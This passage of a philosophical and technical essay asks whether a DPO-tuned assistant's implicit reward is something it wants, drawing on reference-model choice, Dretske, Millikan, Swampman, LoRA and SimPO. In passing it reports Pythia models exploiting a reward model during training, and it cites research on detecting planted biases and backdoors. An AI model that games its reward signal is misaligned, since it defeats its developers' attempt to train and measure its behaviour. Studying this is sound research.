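The method improved length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through SFT scored 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The gains were smaller for a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained as an assistant, which scored 40.3% with ordinary DPO, 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates. Hugging Face's library now offers this kind of updating as an option, but not together with precomputed offsets, which would go out of date. The company also documents a different updating method in *BEMA for Reference Model*.

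Each of these runs has many references, and the implicit reward depends on which one is used. In some of their experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6. After ten soft updates, the original reference makes up only about 0.01% of the current one, which trails the tuned model by about a step. The log-ratio to the final reference therefore reflects little more than the last few updates. A hard update copies the tuned model into the reference, which sets every implicit reward to zero without changing any weight in the tuned model. If the run ends there, a defender who privileges the latest reference must conclude that the assistant is indifferent between all answers.

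The defender could choose the original reference instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues go back to the original SFT model to measure how far training has moved the tuned model. That baseline is sensible for this purpose, but by then the loss no longer uses that model. Choosing it gives up the idea that a reference is privileged because training was using it to score answers.

### How rewards add up over several stages

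Developers often train a model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. Call the successive models $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$. Each intermediate model appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratios of the training stages add up to the log-ratio between the last model and the first. Using a later model as the reference leaves out the earlier terms and gives a different reward for the same final weights.

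The poem example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a round of DPO with labelers who like praise turns reference B into reference A. A second round, with labelers who like criticism, then turns reference A into the tuned model. Beta is 1 in both rounds.

| Answer | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | Reward, round 1 | Reward, round 2 | Reward, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
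| Praise | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.34 | 0.51 |
| Mixed verdict | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Criticism | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Criticism has the highest reward if the reference is the model from the start of the second round, but praise does if the reference is the model from the start of the first. With the two identical weight files, the conflicting rewards came from different training histories. Here both come from a single history, in which each of the two earlier models was the reference for one of this assistant's training runs.

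Adding up the rewards themselves doesn't help unless beta was the same throughout. If beta was 0.5 in the first round and 1 in the second, the totals are 0.09 for praise, 0.20 for the mixed verdict and 0 for criticism, so the mixed verdict now ranks highest. Each of the three answers therefore has the highest reward under some reasonable method of calculating it.

Training in repeated rounds is common. *sDPO* (2024) divides the preference data into portions and uses the model trained on earlier portions as the next reference. Shen and colleagues have the latest model write new answers for each round and then update the reference. They found that, for a fixed total amount of data, more rounds with less data in each led to better results. If a developer doesn't specify a reference, Hugging Face's library uses the model as it stands when the run begins, so each new run gets a new reference.

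Reinforcement learning after DPO adds a stage that may have no reference. Ettinger and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of this last stage for Olmo 3 because they found that training stayed stable without it and the model could change more freely. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the ancestry of the 7-billion-parameter models. Instruct, the ordinary chat version, descends from the base model through the thinking version's SFT checkpoint, then through its own SFT and DPO checkpoints. The reward could therefore be measured against any of four named checkpoints, only one of which served as a DPO reference for this model. Measuring it against the base model instead would add the effects of two rounds of SFT, and much of the reward would probably reflect the model having learned to write like a chat assistant at all.

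A merged model descends from more than one training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT and DPO at Meta, in which the developers averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at each stage. A model averaged from several DPO models is not the product of any one DPO run. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3's thinking version is also a weighted average of two checkpoints, which were trained with different learning rates.

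A defender can always adopt a convention, such as measuring the reward from the start of the latest DPO run, but would still need a reason to believe that this choice correctly identifies what the finished assistant wants. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has neglected the choice of reference model, but it addresses which choice makes training succeed, and success in training doesn't provide that reason.

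### How history can fix what a state is about

But suppose an assistant has gone through a single DPO run with one frozen reference. The defender can then draw on a respectable tradition in the philosophy of mind that holds that the past helps determine what a mental state is about.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a button and a doorbell rings, pressing the button is the triggering cause. The electrician's work is a structuring cause, because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening the garage. For an assistant, the user's prompt triggers the answer, and training is the structuring cause of the network's tendency to respond to such prompts in that way.

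Dretske thinks that learning can give inner states their meaning. One of his examples is a jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly and avoids similar-looking butterflies from then on. Some state in the bird's brain responds to the look of monarchs, and learning has connected this state to turning away because the state indicated a monarch. In Dretske's view, this gives the state the function of indicating monarchs. The state can then be wrong, as when the bird turns away from a harmless butterfly with the same markings.

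Ruth Millikan's account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), relies on selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps explain why hearts exist now. A malformed heart that has never pumped anything still has that function, so we can call it defective. Millikan extends the idea to signs. What a sign is about depends on the systems that use it and the conditions under which using it has worked. A honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because other bees fly where it directs them, and bees that did so in the past found food.

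These theories are attractive mainly because they can explain error. If we looked only at what a state does now, it would be hard to say when it goes wrong, because everything it does would count equally as part of its nature. Training might give a network functions in a similar way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps changes that lower the loss, so some of the network's internal mechanisms exist because they helped lower it. Dretske's account requires only learning, so it can apply even though gradient descent doesn't select among competing copies as natural selection does.

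Even if all this applies to DPO, it doesn't give the assistant a desire whose content is the implicit reward. Natural selection is also comparative. Hearts spread because they pumped blood better than rival versions did, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, not to pump it better than its extinct rivals. The rivals only help explain how hearts came about, and the reference model has a similar place in the assistant's history. If DPO made the poem assistant more critical because labelers chose frank answers, a historical theory would most naturally say that the new machinery functions to produce frank answers. Giving answers that are more probable than they were under reference A is not a plausible function for it.

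Both theories also require an inner state that carries the meaning. In DPO, the training program calculates the log-ratio outside the network, from the outputs of two models. It uses the result to adjust the weights, and the network doesn't need to represent that result. In Millikan's terms, the training program is the user of the log-ratio, and it is no longer running when the assistant answers people. An assistant might contain some other state that represents how good an answer is, and history might help determine what that state is about. Researchers would have to find that state in the network, since the formula for the implicit reward doesn't describe one.

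### A weight file produced by chance

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concludes that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has never learned a word in connection with the things the word refers to. It can't recognize his friends, since it never met them.

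The counterpart here is a file written by a random number generator that happens to match the tuned model's weights exactly. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion, but the example only needs to be possible. Run on the same hardware and software, the chance file would give users exactly the same distribution of answers as the trained one. It would praise poems half the time and help equally well with tax returns. But its history includes no labelers, preference pairs or training reference. If the implicit reward is a log-ratio to the training reference, the chance file has no implicit reward, rather than a low or zero one.

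Many philosophers regard Swampman as a reason to reject historical theories. It seems absurd to say that a creature doesn't want water when it gasps for water and drinks as soon as it finds some. Desire seems a harder case for these theories than knowing a friend's name, because wanting water depends less on past acquaintance with it. If these philosophers are right, the chance file must also have any desires the trained file has, and the implicit reward can't be one of them.

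Millikan and Dretske accept the strange result. In Millikan's view, her theory is about what functions and thoughts are in the actual world, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Our reactions to freak cases are then poor evidence against her theory, just as our ability to imagine something that looks like water but is made of something else is poor evidence against chemistry. This defense is fair, but anyone who accepts it must say that two assistants no user could tell apart differ in what they want, and that one of them wants nothing. Swampman could start to acquire a history by learning, but a deployed model with frozen weights would need further training to do so.

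### Whether the past can move present behavior

The chance file points to a more general objection. Desires are supposed to help explain what an agent does, but past training can affect a network's next token only through the network's present weights, which are the same in the trained file and the chance file. Any difference in desire between the two assistants would therefore have no effect on their answers.

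Dretske illustrates the problem with a soprano whose high notes may shatter a glass, though the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it. He wants meaning to help explain behavior, and his distinction between causes is meant to show how it can. What the jay's inner state indicated in the past explains why the state now causes the bird to turn away. This history accounts for the connection, just as the electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell, but it doesn't act directly on the bird now.

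Dretske's answer explains well how the connection came about, but critics can reply that the objection still holds for the present, because the wiring, once it exists, would work the same way whoever had put it there. The answer helps the implicit reward even less than it helps the jay's beliefs. What the jay's inner state indicated explains its wiring, but in DPO the corresponding explanation is the pattern of the labelers' choices, together with the starting weights and the list of offsets. The implicit reward at the end of training measures the outcome, so it can't also be the structuring cause.

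A defender could borrow another reply from Davidson. Sunburn is by definition damage caused by the sun, so skin in exactly the same condition because of a lamp would not be sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Describing a state by its cause doesn't place the state outside the body. Perhaps the implicit reward is likewise a present state of the assistant that we describe by its past.

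The reply is sound as a general point about states, and it shows that a desire could be described by its history and still be the assistant's own. But the description has to pick out a present condition. In sunburn, that condition is the damaged skin, which a doctor can examine without knowing what the skin looked like last week. In the tuned model, the present condition that DPO leaves behind is the weights and the answer probabilities they produce. The implicit reward compares those probabilities with another model's, so it is more like a child's growth since last year than like the damaged skin.

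### What a historical reading explains

The implicit reward, read as a historical fact relative to a stated starting point, helps to explain why the poem assistant praises half the time even though its most recent labelers preferred criticism. The assistant entered the last round praising 70% of the time, and training moved it only part of the way toward criticism. Someone who looked only at its present probabilities might wrongly conclude that the labelers had liked praise.

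Log-ratios for separate stages can also show when a tendency arose. If an assistant flatters its users, a developer who has kept the checkpoints can see at which stage flattering answers became more probable. Finding out why takes more work. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of stages can't separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. Its experiments therefore compare five sequences, such as SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning and then DPO. The stages before the last one mostly use balanced data, so the model usually enters the last stage with no strong leaning.

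A change in probability need not reflect anyone's preference, either. For Llama 3, Meta's developers added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of chosen answers, partly to preserve their formatting. They also excluded special formatting tokens from the loss because they found that including them could lead to repetitive or abruptly shortened answers. The log-ratio between the finished model and its reference reflects these measures as well as the preference labels. It is also defined for answers unlike any in the preference data, whose probabilities changed only as a side effect of training on other answers.

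The historical reading helps least with prediction. To work out from the reward what the assistant will probably write, one has to add back the reference model's contribution. This gives the tuned model's log-probability for the answer, which anyone running the model can compute without knowing its history.

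## Systems that keep or can rebuild the reference model

Premise 2 of the argument against is that the reference model is not part of the assistant. This is true of an ordinary deployment, but developers also build systems that store the reference, run its weights as part of the tuned model, or query it at every token. If the reference is inside the system, the implicit reward might be intrinsic.

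Premise 2 is clearly true when a developer deletes the reference model. Storing the model on the same server as the assistant without running it changes little, because overwriting it would not change any answer a user gets.

### Low-rank adapters

The reference is harder to separate from the assistant when a developer uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes this technique as freezing a pretrained model and learning a low-rank update for selected weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of numbers by which a layer of the network multiplies its input $x$. The developer leaves the matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The layer then computes:

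$$W'x = Wx + BAx$$

The rank is the width of the thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ (the adapter) contain 131,072 in total. The Hugging Face user jun47 released *gpt-oss-20b-trading*, a stock-trading adapter of about 16 megabytes for an OpenAI model. A server can keep the base model in memory and swap such adapters in and out.

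Leaving out $BAx$ recovers the frozen model exactly. A DPO run that trains only an adapter can therefore use one set of weights for both models, with the adapter on to compute the tuned model's probabilities and off to compute the reference's. If the developer keeps the adapter separate at deployment, all the reference's weights are still in the assistant and help to produce every answer.

Suppose the three answers in the poem example are single tokens and the adapter is on the network's last layer, which gives each token a score. $A$ reduces the layer's input to one number, here 1, and $B$ turns that number into three corrections. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them gives the probabilities.

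| Answer | Frozen weights, $Wx$ | Adapter, $BAx$ | Sum | Probability, adapter off | Probability, adapter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1.95 | −1.03 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mixed verdict | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Criticism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the adapter off, the network is reference A. Adding 0.69 to each correction gives the implicit rewards against A, apart from rounding. This assistant therefore computes its implicit reward, up to a constant, while producing each answer, and the result affects what it writes, so it is among the strongest cases for the view that the reward can belong to the assistant.

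But the case is fragile, because a developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) explains that the merged model needs no extra parameters or computing time. It gives the same answers, but the corrections no longer occur in the calculation. The developer could also split the merged matrix differently, into reference B's scores and corrections of 1.20, 0.69 and 0. Praise would then have the highest reward, and the answers would still be the same. If the corrections were the assistant's desires, an engineer could remove or reverse them without any user being able to tell.

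Real adapters seldom have this simple form. Developers first applied LoRA to matrices in the attention layers, inside the network, and later extended it to others. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so the frozen weights there no longer produce the outputs they would in the reference model. The network then doesn't compute the reference model's probabilities unless someone switches the adapter off and runs the network again.

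Premise 2 is nevertheless false of such a system, because the reference is one of its parts. The log-ratio between its outputs with the adapter on and off is therefore an intrinsic property of the system. But nothing in the system responds to this log-ratio when it writes an answer. (Switching off the adapter also gives the DPO reference only if the frozen weights are the ones that training measured against. If the adapter contains an earlier SFT stage as well, switching it off gives an older model.)

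### Decoding with the log-ratio

Some systems do compare the two models while they answer. Contrastive decoding runs both on the same text and scores each possible next token $v$. In the version in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the score is:

$$g(v) = (1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)} + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the text so far. The log-ratio is the token's implicit reward without the factor beta, and $\alpha$ sets how much the tuned model's probability counts. When $\alpha$ is 1, the result is ordinary decoding, and when it is 0, only the log-ratio matters. The program drops tokens that are far less likely than the tuned model's top choice, then exponentiates and rescales the remaining scores. It picks a token and repeats these steps for the next one.

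Take the poem example again, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and all three answers still in play. Against reference A, praise scores half of −0.34 plus half of $\log 0.5$, or −0.51. The mixed verdict scores −0.40 and criticism −0.46. Rescaling gives the probabilities in the third column:

| Answer | Tuned model alone | With reference A | With reference B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Mixed verdict | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
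| Criticism | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Here, unlike in an ordinary deployment, replacing reference A with reference B changes the most likely answer from a mixed verdict to praise, so the reference affects every answer the system gives.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, go further and always pick the token with the highest log-ratio, aiming to undo the biases that the tuned model inherits from its reference. Across six datasets and four models, their method won between 60% and 99% of comparisons with ordinary decoding, which always picked the same DPO model's most probable token. Their method requires the system to keep the reference and run both models for every token.

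The method also shows why a system can't rely on the log-ratio alone. Words that grammar requires are likely under both models, so their log-ratio is near zero and tokens with higher log-ratios displace them. A token that is very unlikely under the reference can get a huge log-ratio from a small absolute change in probability. Berdoz and colleagues report that maximizing the log-ratio without a limit typically produces degenerate text, so they allow only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the poem example, a cutoff of one half would exclude criticism, and the system would give a mixed verdict.

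A system without the reference can also search, but for probable answers rather than high-reward ones. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues improved a DPO model's answers with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. In the poem example, this search would find praise, which has the lowest reward against A.

Other developers skip tuning and steer a frozen model with a separate scoring function. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which adds a weighted reward to the frozen model's log-probability for each token. The frozen model is both the reference and the model that generates the text, so the reference is present. But the reward comes from the scoring function, and the log-ratio between the steered and unsteered outputs results from adding that reward.

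### Recovering the reference from tuned weights

Most systems don't use the reference model. A defender might still say that a tuned model contains its reference model, because DPO usually starts from the reference model's weights and changes them only slightly.

One merged matrix doesn't reveal what went into it, any more than the number 12 reveals which two numbers someone added. Several merged models with the same base reveal much more, because the base has to differ from each of them by a low-rank matrix. Horwitz and colleagues exploit this in a method called Spectral DeTuning:

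1. Average the tuned matrices as a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each tuned matrix, and keep the best low-rank approximation of what remains as that model's adapter.
3. Subtract the estimated adapters from the tuned matrices, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

With eight DPO-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method recovered the weights from before DPO almost perfectly. The typical squared error was about $10^{-22}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the weights of a single tuned version, and the recovered model's answers closely matched the original's. The method needed all eight versions to match the original's behavior this closely, and it doesn't apply to models whose developers changed all the weights freely. Because the information that identifies the base was in the group,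 the method couldn't recover the base from an exact duplicate of one version if nobody had trained the other seven.

In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, tried to recover a base model from a single tuned one. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris trained a rank-16 adapter on three layers, about 0.3% of the model's parameters, using some 20,000 ordinary web documents. After four days of training on eight processors, the model wrote free-flowing text instead of reasoning step by step. It could also reproduce passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

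Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" but not its weights. Since OpenAI released only the finished model, outsiders can't measure the error. Prompts written as dialogue still sometimes produced a polite chatbot, so some of the assistant remained. The small size of the update suggests that much of the base model's ability was still in the weights. But the web documents supplied the target, and a different set would have led to a different model. A rough likeness also isn't enough to compute an implicit reward, which needs the reference's exact odds between answers, and that reference is often an SFT model rather than a base model.

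### How little tuning changes

Comparisons of models before and after tuning seem to help the defender. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts and checked how its base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these concerned style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot". *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same measure on models trained for reasoning and found that 78.9% of positions kept the same top token even under the more disruptive of two training methods.

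Changes at a small share of token positions can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, not DPO, on tasks with checkable answers. In one 32-billion-parameter model, training left the token probabilities nearly unchanged at more than 98% of positions. The researchers then used the original model to generate solutions to competition mathematics problems, but took a token from the trained model wherever the two differed sharply. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy back to 8%. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

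None of this means that the tuned model contains the reference model. The two pictures in a spot-the-difference puzzle may be 98% identical, but nobody can find the differences by looking at only one. Similarly, the researchers knew which tokens to exchange only because they had both models. Two models that share a top token can also give it different probabilities, so even perfect agreement on top tokens would not determine the log-ratio.

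### Traces of fine-tuning in activations

Tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. They also added the averages to the tuned model's activations to exaggerate its tendencies.

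An AI agent with this material identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models after sending at most five prompts to each pair, while an agent without it managed 39% with up to fifty prompts. The traces were much weaker in models with broader training. Ordinary chat tuning left little or nothing to detect, and the agents failed when an equal amount of unrelated text was mixed into the training data. DPO on a wide range of preference data probably resembles chat tuning more than training on false baking facts.

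Minder and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models use these traces. They replaced the part of a tuned model's activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their own training texts, so the traces affect what the models write. But the tuned model uses only its present activations, and the researchers needed the original model to measure how far those had moved.

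Output probabilities contain similar traces. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's token scores from the tuned model's across ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose scores rose most. For any one context, these differences equal the token log-ratio plus a constant, so the method in effect measures implicit rewards. It found about a third of the biases that other researchers had planted in a model. In a model trained on baking and computer code, one of the clusters it found consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents. Training made those fragments more probable, but that is no reason to say the model wants capital letters. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) recovered a fictional character that had slipped into the training data because the model generating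 the data repeatedly produced the same one.

All these methods need a second model for comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden backdoors, assumes that an investigator has both the base and tuned models but knows nothing about the training.

### Present, extractable or used

The defender's claim that a model "carries" its reference can mean that the information is present in the system, that an outsider can extract it, or that the system itself uses it. These conditions come apart:

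| System | Present? | Extractable by an outsider? | Log-ratio used in answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model, reference deleted | Not in general | Approximately, with outside help | No |
| Reference stored beside the tuned model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate adapter in inner layers | Yes | Yes, by switching it off | No |
| Separate adapter on the last layer only | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a correction |
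| Contrastive decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether an outsider can extract a reward from a tuned model doesn't show whether the reward is intrinsic to it, because extraction depends on what else the outsider has. Sibling models, web documents or a copy of the base model can each make extraction possible without changing the tuned model. A system could also compute and follow a reward that nobody knew how to read.

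If a system stores both the trained model and the reference model, the log-ratio between them is intrinsic to the system, because any duplicate would contain the same two models. But storing a reference doesn't settle which reference counts. A server that stores both reference A and reference B has two conflicting log-ratios, and something must make one of them the assistant's own. The program's use of one reference and not the other can do this, and that use doesn't depend on what happened in training. An intrinsic reward that is a serious candidate for something the assistant wants would therefore have to be defined against a reference the system uses.

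Finding a relevant component in a system does not show that the system uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature researchers find only in the tuned model, such as one for confessing past faults, may play no part in its behavior. Similarly, a system can run both models without using the log-ratio. In *Nudging* (2024), a base model writes the answer and a tuned model supplies words where the base model is uncertain, but the system never calculates the ratio between them. When uncertainty was defined as a top probability below 50%, the base model was uncertain at 11% of positions, which included over 80% of those where tuning made a marked difference.

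### Which system has the reward

In contrastive decoding, the reward belongs to the system of two models and a decoding program. If "assistant" means whatever produces the answers users read, this system is the assistant and premise 2 is false of it. If it means the tuned weights or a running copy of them, the reference is a separate tool. The wider meaning seems better here, because users never receive an answer from the tuned model alone, and defenders of the "extended mind" would readily accept it.

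But this larger system is a different assistant from the tuned model alone. In the poem example, the tuned model alone most often praises, while the system with reference A most often gives a mixed verdict. So evidence that the larger system follows the log-ratio is not evidence that the tuned model does so when deployed without the reference. The larger system also has its own distribution, whose log-ratios to reference A are −0.80, 0.57 and 1.20. These differ from the reward it uses, which is the tuned model's implicit reward (−0.34, 0.41 and 0.69).

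The reward can also steer a model that was never trained with DPO. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a large frozen model writes several continuations of an answer, each a few tokens long. The program scores each continuation by the log-ratio of its probabilities under a small tuned model and that model's untuned version. It keeps the best one and has the large model continue from there. If each continuation is a complete answer, the method amounts to writing several answers and choosing the one with the highest reward.

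When a pair of 7-billion-parameter models guided Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judges preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 37.9% of the time, up from 34.4%, after correction for length. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose weights the researchers couldn't see, the rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models on their own won only about 10% of such comparisons. It would be odd to attribute the small pair's reward to the large model, since the large model's weights are unchanged and a different pair could steer it toward different answers. If the reward belongs to anything, it belongs to the combination of all three models.

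Researchers can also use the log-ratio to select or generate training data, when no assistant is answering anyone. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used one pair of models to find preference pairs with small reward gaps, and trained other models on them. With a tenth of the data, these models outperformed models trained on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses contrastive decoding with a pair of 3-billion-parameter models to generate training answers for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The log-ratio helps shape these larger models, but neither model in the small pair is part of the deployed assistant.

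## Measures of preference that need no reference model

An ordinary deployed assistant doesn't contain its reference model. If its present state includes desires, they have to show up in something the tuned model has by itself. The simplest candidate is the probability that the tuned model gives each answer. Researchers have also read rewards from the scores behind those probabilities and from activity inside the network. All of these would remain if the reference model were deleted. It is hard to show that any of them measures what the assistant prefers, and not just which words it tends to produce or which kinds of text it can tell apart.

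### Log-probability as a reward

Dropping the reference model from the implicit reward leaves $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the tuned model's own log-probability times beta. For the poem example, with beta at 1, this gives:

| Answer | Tuned probability | Log-probability | Reward against A | Reward against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.34 | 0.51 |
| Mixed verdict | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.41 | 0 |
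| Criticism | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The log-probability ranks praise first and criticism last. The implicit reward gives the same order against reference B and the reverse order against reference A. If A was the reference in training, switching from the implicit reward to the log-probability changes the assistant's apparent top preference from criticism to praise.

Putting these log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry model gives a 71% chance of preferring praise to criticism, because 0.5 divided by 0.7 is 0.71. This is also how often the assistant praises when it either praises or criticizes, so the measure adds nothing to what we already know about its behavior. If a preference for praise is just a higher probability of praising, it can't explain why the assistant praises so often.

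### SimPO and the problem of length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a training method on a version of this measure. Their complaint about DPO was that it trains a log-ratio, while the deployed model writes answers from its own probabilities. In their experiments, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs after DPO. They therefore removed the reference model and made the reward the average log-probability per token:

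$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss also subtracts a fixed margin $\gamma$ from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards before applying the logistic function. With the typical values $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the model counts as preferring the chosen answer only when that answer's probability per token is more than about 1.65 times the rejected answer's.

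Dividing by length can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The short answer is almost five million times as probable as the long one, but the long one has a higher average probability per token. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, training had to raise the probabilities of long chosen answers excessively to make up for their length, and the model came to write longer and worse text.

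SimPO did better than DPO in the SimPO paper's tests. On AlpacaEval2, corrected for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant scored 44.7% after SimPO and 40.3% after DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model that had been through SFT scored 21.5% after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO. Such comparisons depend on tuning. In their work on reference policies, Liu and colleagues found that a better choice of beta was enough for DPO to outperform ORPO, another method without a reference model.

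SimPO's reward depends only on the tuned model's own distribution, so it is intrinsic to a running copy, and premise 1 of the argument against doesn't apply to it. But a network with random weights also has such a reward, so the reward can't be enough for having a desire.

Meng and colleagues argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides generation. This is fair for beam search, which often ranks candidates by their average. An assistant that samples its tokens one by one, however, gives each answer in proportion to its total probability, so the 10-token answer above would appear millions of times for every appearance of the other. Of the two reference-free measures, only the total tracks the assistant's actual behavior, and it penalizes length.

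### What entropy regularization assumes

Liu and colleagues also showed what kind of agent would have its own log-probability as its reward. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, weighted by $\alpha$. The derivation then runs as it did for DPO, but without a reference model, and the reward comes out as:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

As in DPO, the normalizing term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use this derivation to give SimPO a theoretical basis. They stress that the division by length and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from it. Dividing by length disturbs the derivation, because the normalizing terms no longer cancel when the two answers differ in length.

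An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a flat reference, as the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning suggested. Reading the log-probability as a desire therefore assumes that an assistant without desires would write every string of tokens equally often. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token with a probability of 0.5 is 50,000 times as likely as it would be under a flat reference, a log-ratio of 10.8. The gap between praise and criticism in the poem example is only 0.92. By this standard, the assistant's strongest preference by far is for writing intelligible English. It may prefer that, but the measure can't distinguish such a preference from knowing the language.

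Removing the reference model from the formula also doesn't make the tuned model independent of its starting point. SimPO has no KL penalty, yet Meng and colleagues found that their tuned models stayed close to their starting models, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. Most text that was likely before tuning is therefore still likely afterwards, and still has a high reward.

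Çağatan and Akgün tested what happens without those safeguards. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a separate reward model to score the summaries generated during training. At a learning rate that suited KL-penalized training, models of every size trained with the entropy bonus soon began to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT starting point even at much lower learning rates. The smallest model improved at a lower learning rate, but about as much as it did with the entropy bonus set to zero. These were single runs, so the differences between sizes may be noise. The researchers suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because its fixed dataset and its margin partly replace the reference model.

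Later work on the margin uses the starting model to set a training target. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, found SimPO's margin hard to set. On pairs with small reward gaps, lowering it from 6 to 1 raised one model's win rate from 3% to 49%. Their method divides the gap between the two average log-probabilities by the size of their sum, which removes beta and keeps the result between −1 and 1. They choose the target for this ratio from the distribution of gaps in the model before training, typically its 90th to 95th percentile when the gaps are small. The method therefore takes one number per dataset from the starting model, whereas DPO takes one per preference pair from the reference model. Computing the reward after training still requires only the tuned model, although the starting model influenced how training shaped that reward.

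### Logits as a value function

The scores that a language model's last layer gives to the possible next tokens are called logits. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, point out that the formula that turns logits into probabilities also describes an ideal agent in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

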